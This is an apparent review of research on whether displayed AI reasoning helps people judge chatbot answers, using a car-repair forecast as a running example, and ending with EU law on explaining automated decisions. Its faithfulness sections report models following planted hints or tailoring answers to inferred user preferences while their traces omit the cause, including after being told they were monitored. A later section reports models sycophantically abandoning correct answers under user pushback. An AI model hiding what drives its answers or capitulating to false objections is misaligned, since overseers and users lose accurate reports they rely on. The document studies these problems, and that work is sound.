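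Two-sided explanations could still be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than doubting a right one. A car owner who wrongly accepts "about 2 weeks" may be without a car for 8 more weeks, while one who wrongly doubts it spends a few extra minutes on the phone. In the table, two-sided explanations seemed to make users more doubtful, but the 8-point difference in rejecting wrong answers could be due to chance.

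The quality of the opposing argument matters too. The researchers asked the model for reasons why the answer might be wrong, whether or not it was. In one published example, the answer is right, and the opposing argument lists mistakes someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong. If such an argument sounds equally strong for every answer, it will only make people more doubtful. A specific objection, such as "The stock list is a week old", is more useful because the owner can check whether it matters.

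### Explanations compared with sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources, separately and together. Its 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and Theta got half of them wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations to support whichever answer the researchers specified, so every answer, right or wrong, had a fluent argument for it.

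The first two columns below show how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The last two show the results of the accuracy formula for the AI in the experiment and for an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would behave the same way with both.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
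|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. This happened even though people clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

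When the AI was wrong, people who clicked the links it gave were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Part of that gap may be due to other differences between people who click and people who don't. The links were all real and mostly led to accurate pages, which isn't always true of links from chatbots.

The best display depends on how accurate the AI is. With the AI in the experiment, which was wrong half the time, sources alone gave the highest accuracy. By the same calculation, sources and an explanation together would do better once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, and an explanation alone would do better than sources alone above about 75%. These thresholds are rough, because a more accurate AI might change people's behaviour, but they show that the experiment's result doesn't establish what a better chatbot should display.

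Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After seeing only an answer, 71% of people wrote a follow-up question when the AI was right and 65% when it was wrong. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28%. An owner who reads a good explanation of why the repair should take 2 weeks may therefore be less likely to ask where the stock information came from, even when that information is wrong.

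### Whether people notice flaws in the reasoning

An AI's reasoning can reveal that its answer is wrong if the reasoning contains a visible mistake. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half.

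People usually accepted wrong answers even when the explanation disproved them. They agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that came with consistent ones. The contradictions probably helped people reject wrong answers, but they occurred in three questions that may have differed from the others in other ways.

Whether an AI sounds confident can affect people's acceptance of its answers as much as whether its reasoning is flawed. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people an AI's answers to six factual questions. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted mistake, and it ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing doubt, or neither. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning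 ended with certainty and 84% when it ended with doubt, although the researchers had added these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound.

The lower acceptance of flawed reasoning may not reflect better judgement. In the example Sun and colleagues print, the reasoning places Miami in California but still concludes, correctly, that Miami is not on the West Coast. Someone who rejected that answer because of the mistake would have been wrong. The experiment also had no group that saw answers without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning helped overall. Results did not clearly differ between people who saw the reasoning at once, after a delay or at the press of a button, but each of those groups had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

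The layout of the reasoning may affect how easily people find a mistake. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them reasoning that GPT-5 had written for the same problems, in six formats. For the repair, a step-by-step trace might read, "The list showed one part last week, so the part is probably there, so the job should take about 2 weeks." A plan would state the method (check the stock, then estimate the work) and then carry it out. A decomposition would divide the problem into smaller questions and answer them in order.

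To test whether people could find errors, the researchers planted one mistake in some of the traces. A false alarm means someone reported an error in a trace that had none.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several traces | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
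| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Decomposition | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Filled-in template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions but are better at checking simple traces. The evidence for the preference is weak, because 13 people chose the plan, 11 chose the decomposition and 11 chose the simple trace. The differences in false alarms also rest on few judgements, because each person looked for errors in each format only once. The percentages would fit 2 false alarms out of 26 for simple traces and 5 out of 24 for decompositions.

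People found errors in decompositions almost as often as in simple traces, so plans show the clearest difference between what people liked and what helped them. Even that comparison isn't entirely fair, because the problems included arithmetic, logic and factual questions, but the researchers planted errors in the factual questions only for decompositions and templates. The results are a good reason to test a popular layout before using it, but they don't establish that simple traces are best.

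Structure also didn't make the important steps obvious. When asked which step led most directly to the answer, people agreed only modestly in every format, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A user who doesn't know that the forecast depends on the stock list may spend her time checking the labour estimate.

### Reasoning with the answer hidden

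One small experiment found a large benefit from explanations. In *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers used a diagram of who trusted whom in an online community to estimate how much one member trusted another. Each answered the same 12 questions with and without step-by-step reasoning from a language model. With the reasoning, accuracy was 28.97% higher and confidence 24.73% higher. The accuracy figure is probably a relative increase, such as from 50% to about 64%, because a rise of 28.97 percentage points isn't possible with 240 answers in each condition.

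The result conflicts less with the other experiments than it seems to, because Wang and colleagues compared showing people the AI's reasoning with giving them no AI help, whereas most of the others compared an answer with reasoning to the same answer without it. The volunteers had never done this kind of task, so the reasoning may have taught them how to do it. They also saw every question twice, which gave them a second chance to work it out.

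The researchers also hid the model's final answer so that people would read the reasoning carefully. This may have helped because people couldn't simply copy the answer, although the reasoning may often have revealed it. *Graphionale*, a 2026 experiment, uses a similar design. Its participants answer first, read the model's reasoning without an explicit answer, and then decide whether to change their minds. *Graphionale* cites earlier work that found people think more analytically when they see no recommendation.

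Testing whether hiding the answer matters would require showing two groups the same reasoning but giving only one group the answer. Fernandes and colleagues came close by hiding the answer behind a button. Participants in that group did worse, but they also used a different model. The two results may also differ because people have more to learn from the AI's reasoning on a new task than on a logic problem.

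### Why reasoning can persuade without informing

Fluency is the explanation with the most support. When a text is easy to follow, readers feel that they understand the subject and may take that feeling as a sign that the text is right. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so the feeling is a poor guide to whether their answers are right.

Data from Palod and colleagues fit this account. After each problem, they asked people whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the full traces. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, with instructions to defend the answer, so even clear and convincing ones could not describe how the first model had reached it.

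The published percentages can also be used to calculate how these ratings related to whether the answer was right. Among the full traces, people rated 113 helpful and 87 not helpful. The AI's answer was right for 62 of the 113 (55%) and 38 of the 87 (44%). A helpful rating was therefore a weak sign of a right answer, but people accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and only 36% of the others. However, they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

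Fernandes and colleagues found another sign of fluency in how people rated the chatbot. Summaries and full traces both made it seem more interesting and exciting, and people who rated it higher on these qualities overestimated their own scores more. Once the researchers took this appeal into account, trust no longer clearly predicted overestimation. But the estimated effect of showing reasoning through this appeal was small, adding little more than a tenth of a problem out of ten to people's overestimates. People also rated the chatbot after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason.

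The length of the reasoning has a less consistent effect. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer, but in the hiring experiment, three lines of reasoning produced almost the same agreement as one. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, full traces raised trust no more than summaries did. The presence of any reasoning may affect trust more than its length does. If so, shortening a trace would save readers time but would not prevent unwarranted trust.

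Another reason is that testing each step of an argument takes more effort than reading it and finding it plausible, and a fluent argument makes testing seem less necessary. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, about one in ten people who saw full traces described them as a burden, and some asked the chatbot for something shorter. More than a third of those who saw full traces said they had used the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw summaries.

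### When reasoning would help the car's owner

Reasoning is most likely to help when it contains a claim that the user can check against something outside the answer. "The part is in stock according to last week's list" gives the owner a fact to check and someone to ask, but "After considering all the relevant factors, a short repair is most likely" gives her nothing to check, however well it reads. The experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this. Of the two additions, only sources lowered agreement with wrong answers when shown alone.

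The owner also needs to use what she already knows. Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking users for their own thoughts before showing them the model's. About 21% of the people who saw full traces and 29% of those who saw summaries described working out an answer before comparing it with the AI's. But everyone in the hiring experiment had to answer first, and seeing the AI's reasoning still made them give too little weight to the personality rating. A specific question, such as "Has the workshop told you anything about the part?", might work better for the owner.

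Showing the reasoning could help when a forecast has two peaks, but these experiments didn't test this because each of their questions had one right answer. Even when the final answer is only "about 2 weeks", the trace might include the fact that the repair will take 10 weeks if someone has used the part, so the owner would learn about the second peak. A summary with only the argument for 2 weeks would leave that out, and she would probably trust the answer more than if she had seen no reasoning.

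Most of the experiments also stopped once people had accepted or rejected an answer. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds a measure of how often a user's feedback on a wrong answer leads the model to a right one. For example, if the owner reads that the forecast relies on last week's list, she can reply that the workshop used the part yesterday, and the system should then change its answer to about 10 weeks.

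## What a user needs in order to challenge an answer

The owner can correct the forecast by replying that the workshop used the part yesterday only if the system really based its answer on the stock list, she can find out about the part without too much effort, and the system changes its forecast when she is right. Each condition can fail separately. A chatbot may display a reason that had little to do with its answer, give one that would take days to check, or acknowledge the owner's correction and still forecast 2 weeks.

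### Planting a hint to test displayed reasoning

Displayed reasoning is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. Reading the text can't settle this, because an invented reason can look as good as the real one. Researchers therefore introduce a cause themselves and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
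2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a professor favours option C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

In the repair example, the owner might mention that she is going on holiday in 3 weeks. If the forecast then drops from 10 weeks to 2 and the trace covers only the stock list, it has left out the remark that caused the change. If she then disputed the stock list, she would not be challenging the actual reason for the new forecast.

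Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what changed its answer.

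Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5%. The last two hints are also the most likely to come up in an ordinary conversation.

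These percentages depend heavily on how the traces are judged. With Claude Sonnet 4, Young's main judge, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B was 68.3%. With a second method, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, it was 98.9%, and the overall rate was 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, but this doesn't show that the model had become more faithful, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledging them.

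### Easy hints and hints that take work

The newest models still sometimes follow simple hints without mentioning them. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each on 60 science questions it could already answer. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. They measured how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for two of the models and 38 points for GPT-5.5.

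A harder hint encoded the wrong answer in a small puzzle, such as adding the positions of X and D in the alphabet (counting A as 0) and taking the remainder after dividing by 4. The sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which stands for option C. Most models followed such hints only slightly more often than chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them often, but its traces almost always showed the calculation.

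In 2025, Emmons and colleagues proposed that a model can copy an answer without writing anything down but has to use its trace as working space for a longer calculation. The results fit this explanation, though Dhoot and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were unable to solve the puzzles without writing out the steps or were just less likely to follow a hint once they had worked it out. In the repair example, the trace would probably show how the model combined a stock list, a delivery time and a labour estimate into a forecast. Taking the owner's holiday into account requires no calculation, so the trace could easily leave out its influence.

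Information outside the user's message can influence an answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences and asked about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. When answers matched the preference, every model's trace was less likely to mention tailoring the answer if the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than if it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model's trace was also less likely to mention the tailoring when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it.

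Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Most of the questions had no single right answer, so the results don't show how often a model would tailor a factual forecast. But an assistant with access to the owner's calendar could know about her holiday without her mentioning it, and she would have even less reason to suspect that the holiday had influenced the answer.

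The hint test detects only omissions, but a trace can be unfaithful in other ways. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties. A trace is sufficient if it contains the information that leads to the answer, complete if the question adds little information about the answer beyond what the trace contains, and necessary if the model uses the trace to reach the answer. A trace that omits the holiday is incomplete, even if the model used all the trace's information about the stock list.

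Researchers can test whether a model uses its trace by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three models to steer them away from something they normally included in more than 99% of their answers. The share of answers that included it fell by 73 to 92 percentage points. Traces can therefore strongly affect answers, but they can still leave out other causes.

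### What a summary removes

Many products don't show users the model's full reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that its interface returns a summary of Claude's reasoning written by a different model, never the full trace. On newer Claude models, it returns no reasoning text unless the developer requests it. Some of these models may also refuse a user's request to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

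The reasoning trace and its summary can each leave out the reason the user needs. If a trace mentions the decisive fact 70% of the time, and the summary keeps it in 80% of those cases, the user sees it 56% of the time. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summarizing model can't restore a cause that the trace left out. It may also drop a detail that seems minor, such as the date of the stock list.

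Young found a similar loss between traces and final answers. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A user who saw only that model's final answers would not have learned about the hints.

Summaries also make the test results harder to interpret. Dhoot and colleagues don't state whether the traces they judged from closed models were full traces or summaries. If the traces were summaries, some of the measured concealment may have happened when another model shortened them.

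### An argument can be worth checking even if it is unfaithful

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, whether an explanation lets the user verify the answer matters more than whether it is faithful. People often reach a conclusion quickly and construct an argument for it afterwards. Someone else can check whether that argument holds even though it doesn't describe how they reached the conclusion.

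Users can still check the reasons given in an unfaithful trace, which is a good argument against discarding all such traces. If a chatbot gives the stock list as the reason for its forecast, the owner can ring the workshop to check whether the part is there, whatever actually produced the forecast. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats a trace's validity as separate from its faithfulness. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee good reasoning, and an unfaithful trace may still contain a sound argument.

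Faithfulness matters more once the owner wants the system to change its answer. If she proves that the part is gone but the forecast actually depended on her holiday, the system may keep its answer and give a new reason. She would know that the forecast was wrong, which is enough if she makes the decision. If an insurer's program makes it, she also needs to know which facts the program used.

### How much effort a check takes

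People are more likely to check an answer when checking takes much less effort than working out the answer themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five studies, with 731 participants in total, that tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and only one was connected to the start. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some groups, it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the suggested exit was wrong.

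The first study compared suggestions with and without highlighted routes among 340 people. On small mazes, the route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, because they could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference on medium mazes either. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and gave more right answers.

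When the AI instead described the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighted line but took much more work to follow through the maze. In another study, a larger bonus for right answers also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that people would give up more pay for the AI's help when the maze was harder or the explanation simpler.

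Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion when the suggested route turned blue after crossing a wall. This group had only 15 people, who saw about 45 wrong suggestions between them. Even if people accepted 5% of such suggestions in the long run, a group of this size would accept none about one time in ten. A program that can colour the route after a wall has also found the mistake, and it would do better to choose another exit. The result shows that people reject errors they can see at a glance, but not that an AI system can make errors visible when it has not detected them.

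Fok and Weld found the same pattern when they compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation never clearly produced such a gain. Most of those explanations described how the AI had reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced it. The pattern is suggestive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had appeared, so knowing which experiments succeeded could have influenced what they counted as verifiable.

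Their variation on the maze shows that whether an explanation is enough to check an answer depends on the question. A highlighted route proves that an exit is reachable, but to check that it is the nearest exit, the user needs the shortest route to every exit. Likewise, the owner can check "the workshop has the part" with one phone call, but can't check "60%" against a single repair.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

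Checking a long text takes many small steps, and an interface can make each one easier. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from the source documents. The interface also marks unsupported claims and shows relevant claims that the answer omitted.

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers from NASA. Each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on four papers about missions to Mars, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary source citations for the other.

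| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the AI's text kept (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered trust and usability, but the small differences in confidence and in the amount of text people kept could be due to chance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people had little time to edit because they had to learn a new interface and had only about 20 minutes per task. The participants were unpaid volunteers. Another 12 people finished the study but were excluded, some because the system had been too slow for them to use properly.

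Keeping most of the text also isn't necessarily overreliance, since a user may have checked every claim and found it correct. Users may also rewrite text that was already correct, so to find out whether PaperTrail helps people correct errors, researchers would need to count the errors in each text before and after editing. In tests on two sets of scientific claims, PaperTrail recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims, so a user can't assume that it has found everything in the papers.

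*ReTrace* (2025) draws long reasoning traces as a timeline or as nested blocks to make them easier to follow. People who used either drawing summarized the model's strategy better than people who read the raw text. When asked how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work, people who used the nested blocks were typically off by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for people who read the raw text. The groups were small, and a user who can see where a model checked its work still doesn't know whether the check was right. But a drawing like this could help the owner find the one line about the stock list in several hundred words.

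### What a successful objection should change

Suppose the owner finds a supplier's page that lists which workshops have the part. The page is right 90% of the time, both for workshops that have it and for workshops that don't, and it shows the part in stock at hers. That entry is nine times as likely if the part is there (90%) as if it isn't (10%). To update the forecast, the system multiplies the current odds by nine:

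(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.90 / 0.10) = 13.5

Odds of 13.5 to 1 are a probability of 13.5/14.5, or about 93%. The mean repair time falls from 5.2 weeks to 0.93 × 2 + 0.07 × 10, or about 2.6 weeks. This assumes that the page doesn't get its information from last week's stock list. If it copies the list, it adds no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 60%.

Other discoveries would have different effects:

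| What the owner finds out | Chance that the part is in stock | Mean (weeks) | Central 95% interval (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60% | 5.2 | 1.1 to 11.5 |
| The stock list was for another workshop | 50% | 6.0 | 1.2 to 11.6 |
| The supplier's page shows the part in stock | 93% | 2.6 | 1.0 to 10.4 |
| The supplier's page shows it out of stock | 14% | 8.9 | 1.5 to 11.9 |
| The workshop confirms that it has the part | 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 |

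A user who discredits a reason for an answer hasn't shown that the answer is wrong. If the stock list belonged to another workshop, the forecast goes back to even odds, as it was before the list, and the owner still doesn't know that the repair will take 10 weeks.

Naming the two scenarios shows her which fact matters most. With only the interval, she might spend an afternoon proving that the mechanics finish half a week sooner than the system assumed, which would lower the mean by half a week and leave the second peak almost as likely to cause trouble. One phone call about the part could move the mean by more than 3 weeks.

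She could also reasonably conclude from the interval that her objection had no effect. After she submits the supplier's page, the chance of a long repair falls from 40% to 7%, but the upper end of the interval moves only from 11.5 to 10.4 weeks.

### Designs that let users dispute an answer

The most direct design lets the user edit an assumption and see the new result. For the repair, the screen could list the chance that the part is in stock, the expected repair time if it is and if it isn't, and the date of the stock list. If the owner enters the supplier's page as evidence, the system should prompt her to estimate how reliable the page is instead of letting her set the probability to 100%. An editable number is useful only if the system uses it to calculate the forecast. If a chatbot lists its assumptions after choosing an answer, it could change the list without changing the answer.

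An argument graph can show reasons that are hard to express as numbers. It puts each claim in a box and draws arrows for support and attack. Under a common rule proposed by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, a program accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process. Suppose "the list shows one part" supports a forecast of a short repair, and "someone may have used it since" attacks that reason. The program rejects the reason until the owner adds "the workshop counted its stock this morning and had one". The program then rejects the attack and restores the forecast.

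*TRACE* (2026) proposes a detailed record of this kind, which logs each claim, its evidence, what has been tested, what is missing and how the record has changed. In its flood rescue example, a program reading the record pauses one branch of the plan, requests evidence for it and lets another go ahead. An assistant arranging the owner's hire car could similarly book only the first week, which she would almost certainly need in either case, and wait for the workshop's answer before booking more.

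A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Suppose an insurer pays for a hire car only if the predicted repair time is under 6 weeks. The mean repair time is 10 − 8p weeks, where p is the probability that the part is in stock, so the insurer pays when p is above 50%. If its program puts p at 40%, it predicts 6.8 weeks and the insurer refuses to pay. The useful explanation is "we would have paid if the part had been more likely than not to be in stock". If the supplier's page shows the part in stock, p rises to 86% and the prediction falls to 3.1 weeks, so the insurer should reverse its refusal.

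But a counterfactual explanation may cover only what she could do differently next time, such as choosing another workshop, and leave out the incorrect stock figure. To contest the decision, she needs an explanation that includes the facts the program used about her case, with their sources and dates.

Human review covers objections that the program has no field for, such as one based on a letter from the workshop or one arguing that a rule doesn't fit the case. The reviewer needs the owner's new evidence and the authority to reverse the decision. A reviewer who sees only the program's answer and reasoning may accept a wrong answer, as participants in the earlier experiments often did when the explanation was fluent.

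PaperTrail and *ReTrace* tested whether people could see the structure of an answer, but not whether their objections changed it. Two of the five successful cases in Fok and Weld's comparison come somewhat closer, because they used interactive explanations. To test a contestable design directly, researchers could give people forecasts based on a false fact and measure how many find the error, how many submit a correction and how often the forecast improves. They would also need to include correct forecasts and record how often users' objections lead the system to abandon them.

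### When the objection is wrong

Language models often change a right answer because a user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed their answers in 4–11% of cases after being asked "Are you sure?" and in 15–34% when the user asserted something false. Some of the models, such as o3, are now old, but newer tests find the same weakness. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student solutions to engineering problems along with the student's claim that the work was wrong. The models differed more in their ability to resist this claim than in their ability to solve the problems, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how it will handle an objection.

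A plausible argument can be more misleading than a bare assertion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises along with wrong suggestions from the user. By far the most damaging suggestions came with a justification that another model had written when it got the same exercise wrong. A user could easily recreate this situation by pasting one chatbot's mistaken argument into another.

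Resisting every objection would be no better, because the model would then keep its wrong answers too. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures both kinds of change. If a model is right with probability a, abandons a right answer with probability k and corrects a wrong one with probability c, its accuracy after an objection is

a(1 − k) + (1 − a)c

An objection therefore improves accuracy on average only if the model's starting accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). Suppose the model abandons 10% of its correct answers (k) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (c) when a user objects. The threshold is then 75%. At these same rates, a model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 84%.

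How much the model could write before answering again also mattered. In three tests of Qwen models, an objection with no new information left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower when the limit was 96 tokens, but raised it by 3.8 to 5.7 percentage points when the limit was 1,024. *Not One Belief* (2026) found instead that such objections led models to abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. Reply length may explain part of the difference, but the studies also differed in other ways.

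Even when a model changes a wrong answer to a right one, it may have done so for a bad reason. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests whether models switch to right answers as well as wrong ones, and in both cases the objections may include invented justifications and citations. A model that accepts a fake citation for a right answer improves its score without evaluating the evidence, and it may later accept a fake citation for a wrong answer.

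In the repair example, the system should weigh the owner's objection by how informative it is, not by how confident she sounds. If owners insist that the part is in stock as often when it isn't as when it is, her insistence should leave the probability at 60%. If they say so 70% of the time when it is in stock and 30% of the time when it isn't, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3.5 and the probability to 78%. A chatbot can find out which case applies by asking, "How do you know?" An owner who has just spoken to the workshop has much better evidence than one who is only hopeful.

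*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that a user who doubts a right answer is the least able to notice that the model was wrong to retract it. The system could therefore keep showing the old forecast beside the new one and give the evidence for the change: "60% before, 93% now, because the supplier's page shows the part in stock." If the only reason given is that the owner disagreed, she can see that no new evidence supports the revised forecast.

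## What the law requires AI systems to disclose

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, links this duty to the risk of impersonation and deceit. The article doesn't require the chatbot to show how likely its answer is to be right or what the answer is based on. A chatbot that showed the car's owner the old forecast, the new one and the evidence for the change would therefore do more than the law requires.

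People have stronger rights when an organization uses an AI system to make a decision about them, such as whether to give them a loan. These are mostly rights to the reasons for the decision, and they seldom cover the system's uncertainty.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must include its own safeguards.

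Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision and about its expected consequences. Article 12 requires the organization to answer concisely and in plain language, and the preamble recommends visual aids where appropriate. None of these provisions mentions a margin of error or the probability that a prediction is wrong.

Companies that only calculate scores could once avoid these articles by saying that someone else had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had told a person who was refused a loan their score and roughly how it was calculated, but refused to disclose how much each factor counted. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise,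 the agency could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, even if the lender said it didn't know how the score worked.

The meaning of "strongly" is open to dispute. Article 22 probably applies if an insurance clerk refuses every claim for which the program predicts a repair time of more than 6 weeks, provided the refusal affects the customer seriously enough. It probably doesn't apply if she reads the forecast, rings the workshop and then decides for herself.

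### A refused €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the most detailed ruling on what a person can learn about an automated score. A mobile phone company refused to give a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had told CK that her score, a forecast of her future behaviour, gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

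She won, but learned nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to act on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its duty, although the company had provided no new information. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
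- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the company had told the truth. She had reason to doubt it, because the information she had received showed a very good credit rating, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month.

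The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. In February 2025, more than five years after CK won her first judgment, the Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The company must give this explanation however complex its calculations are.

The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The explanation has to let CK understand which of her data the program used and how. The Vienna court could decide that it is enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. The Court did not make this method compulsory.

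The Court also dealt with the two conflicting ratings. CK can demand a copy of the credit profile that the phone company received. If that profile differs from the one Dun & Bradstreet told her about, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it obtained that result. She can check whether the underlying data are correct by using her general right of access to her personal data, which is separate from the right to an explanation.

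The Court held that a company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR rules out a law like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

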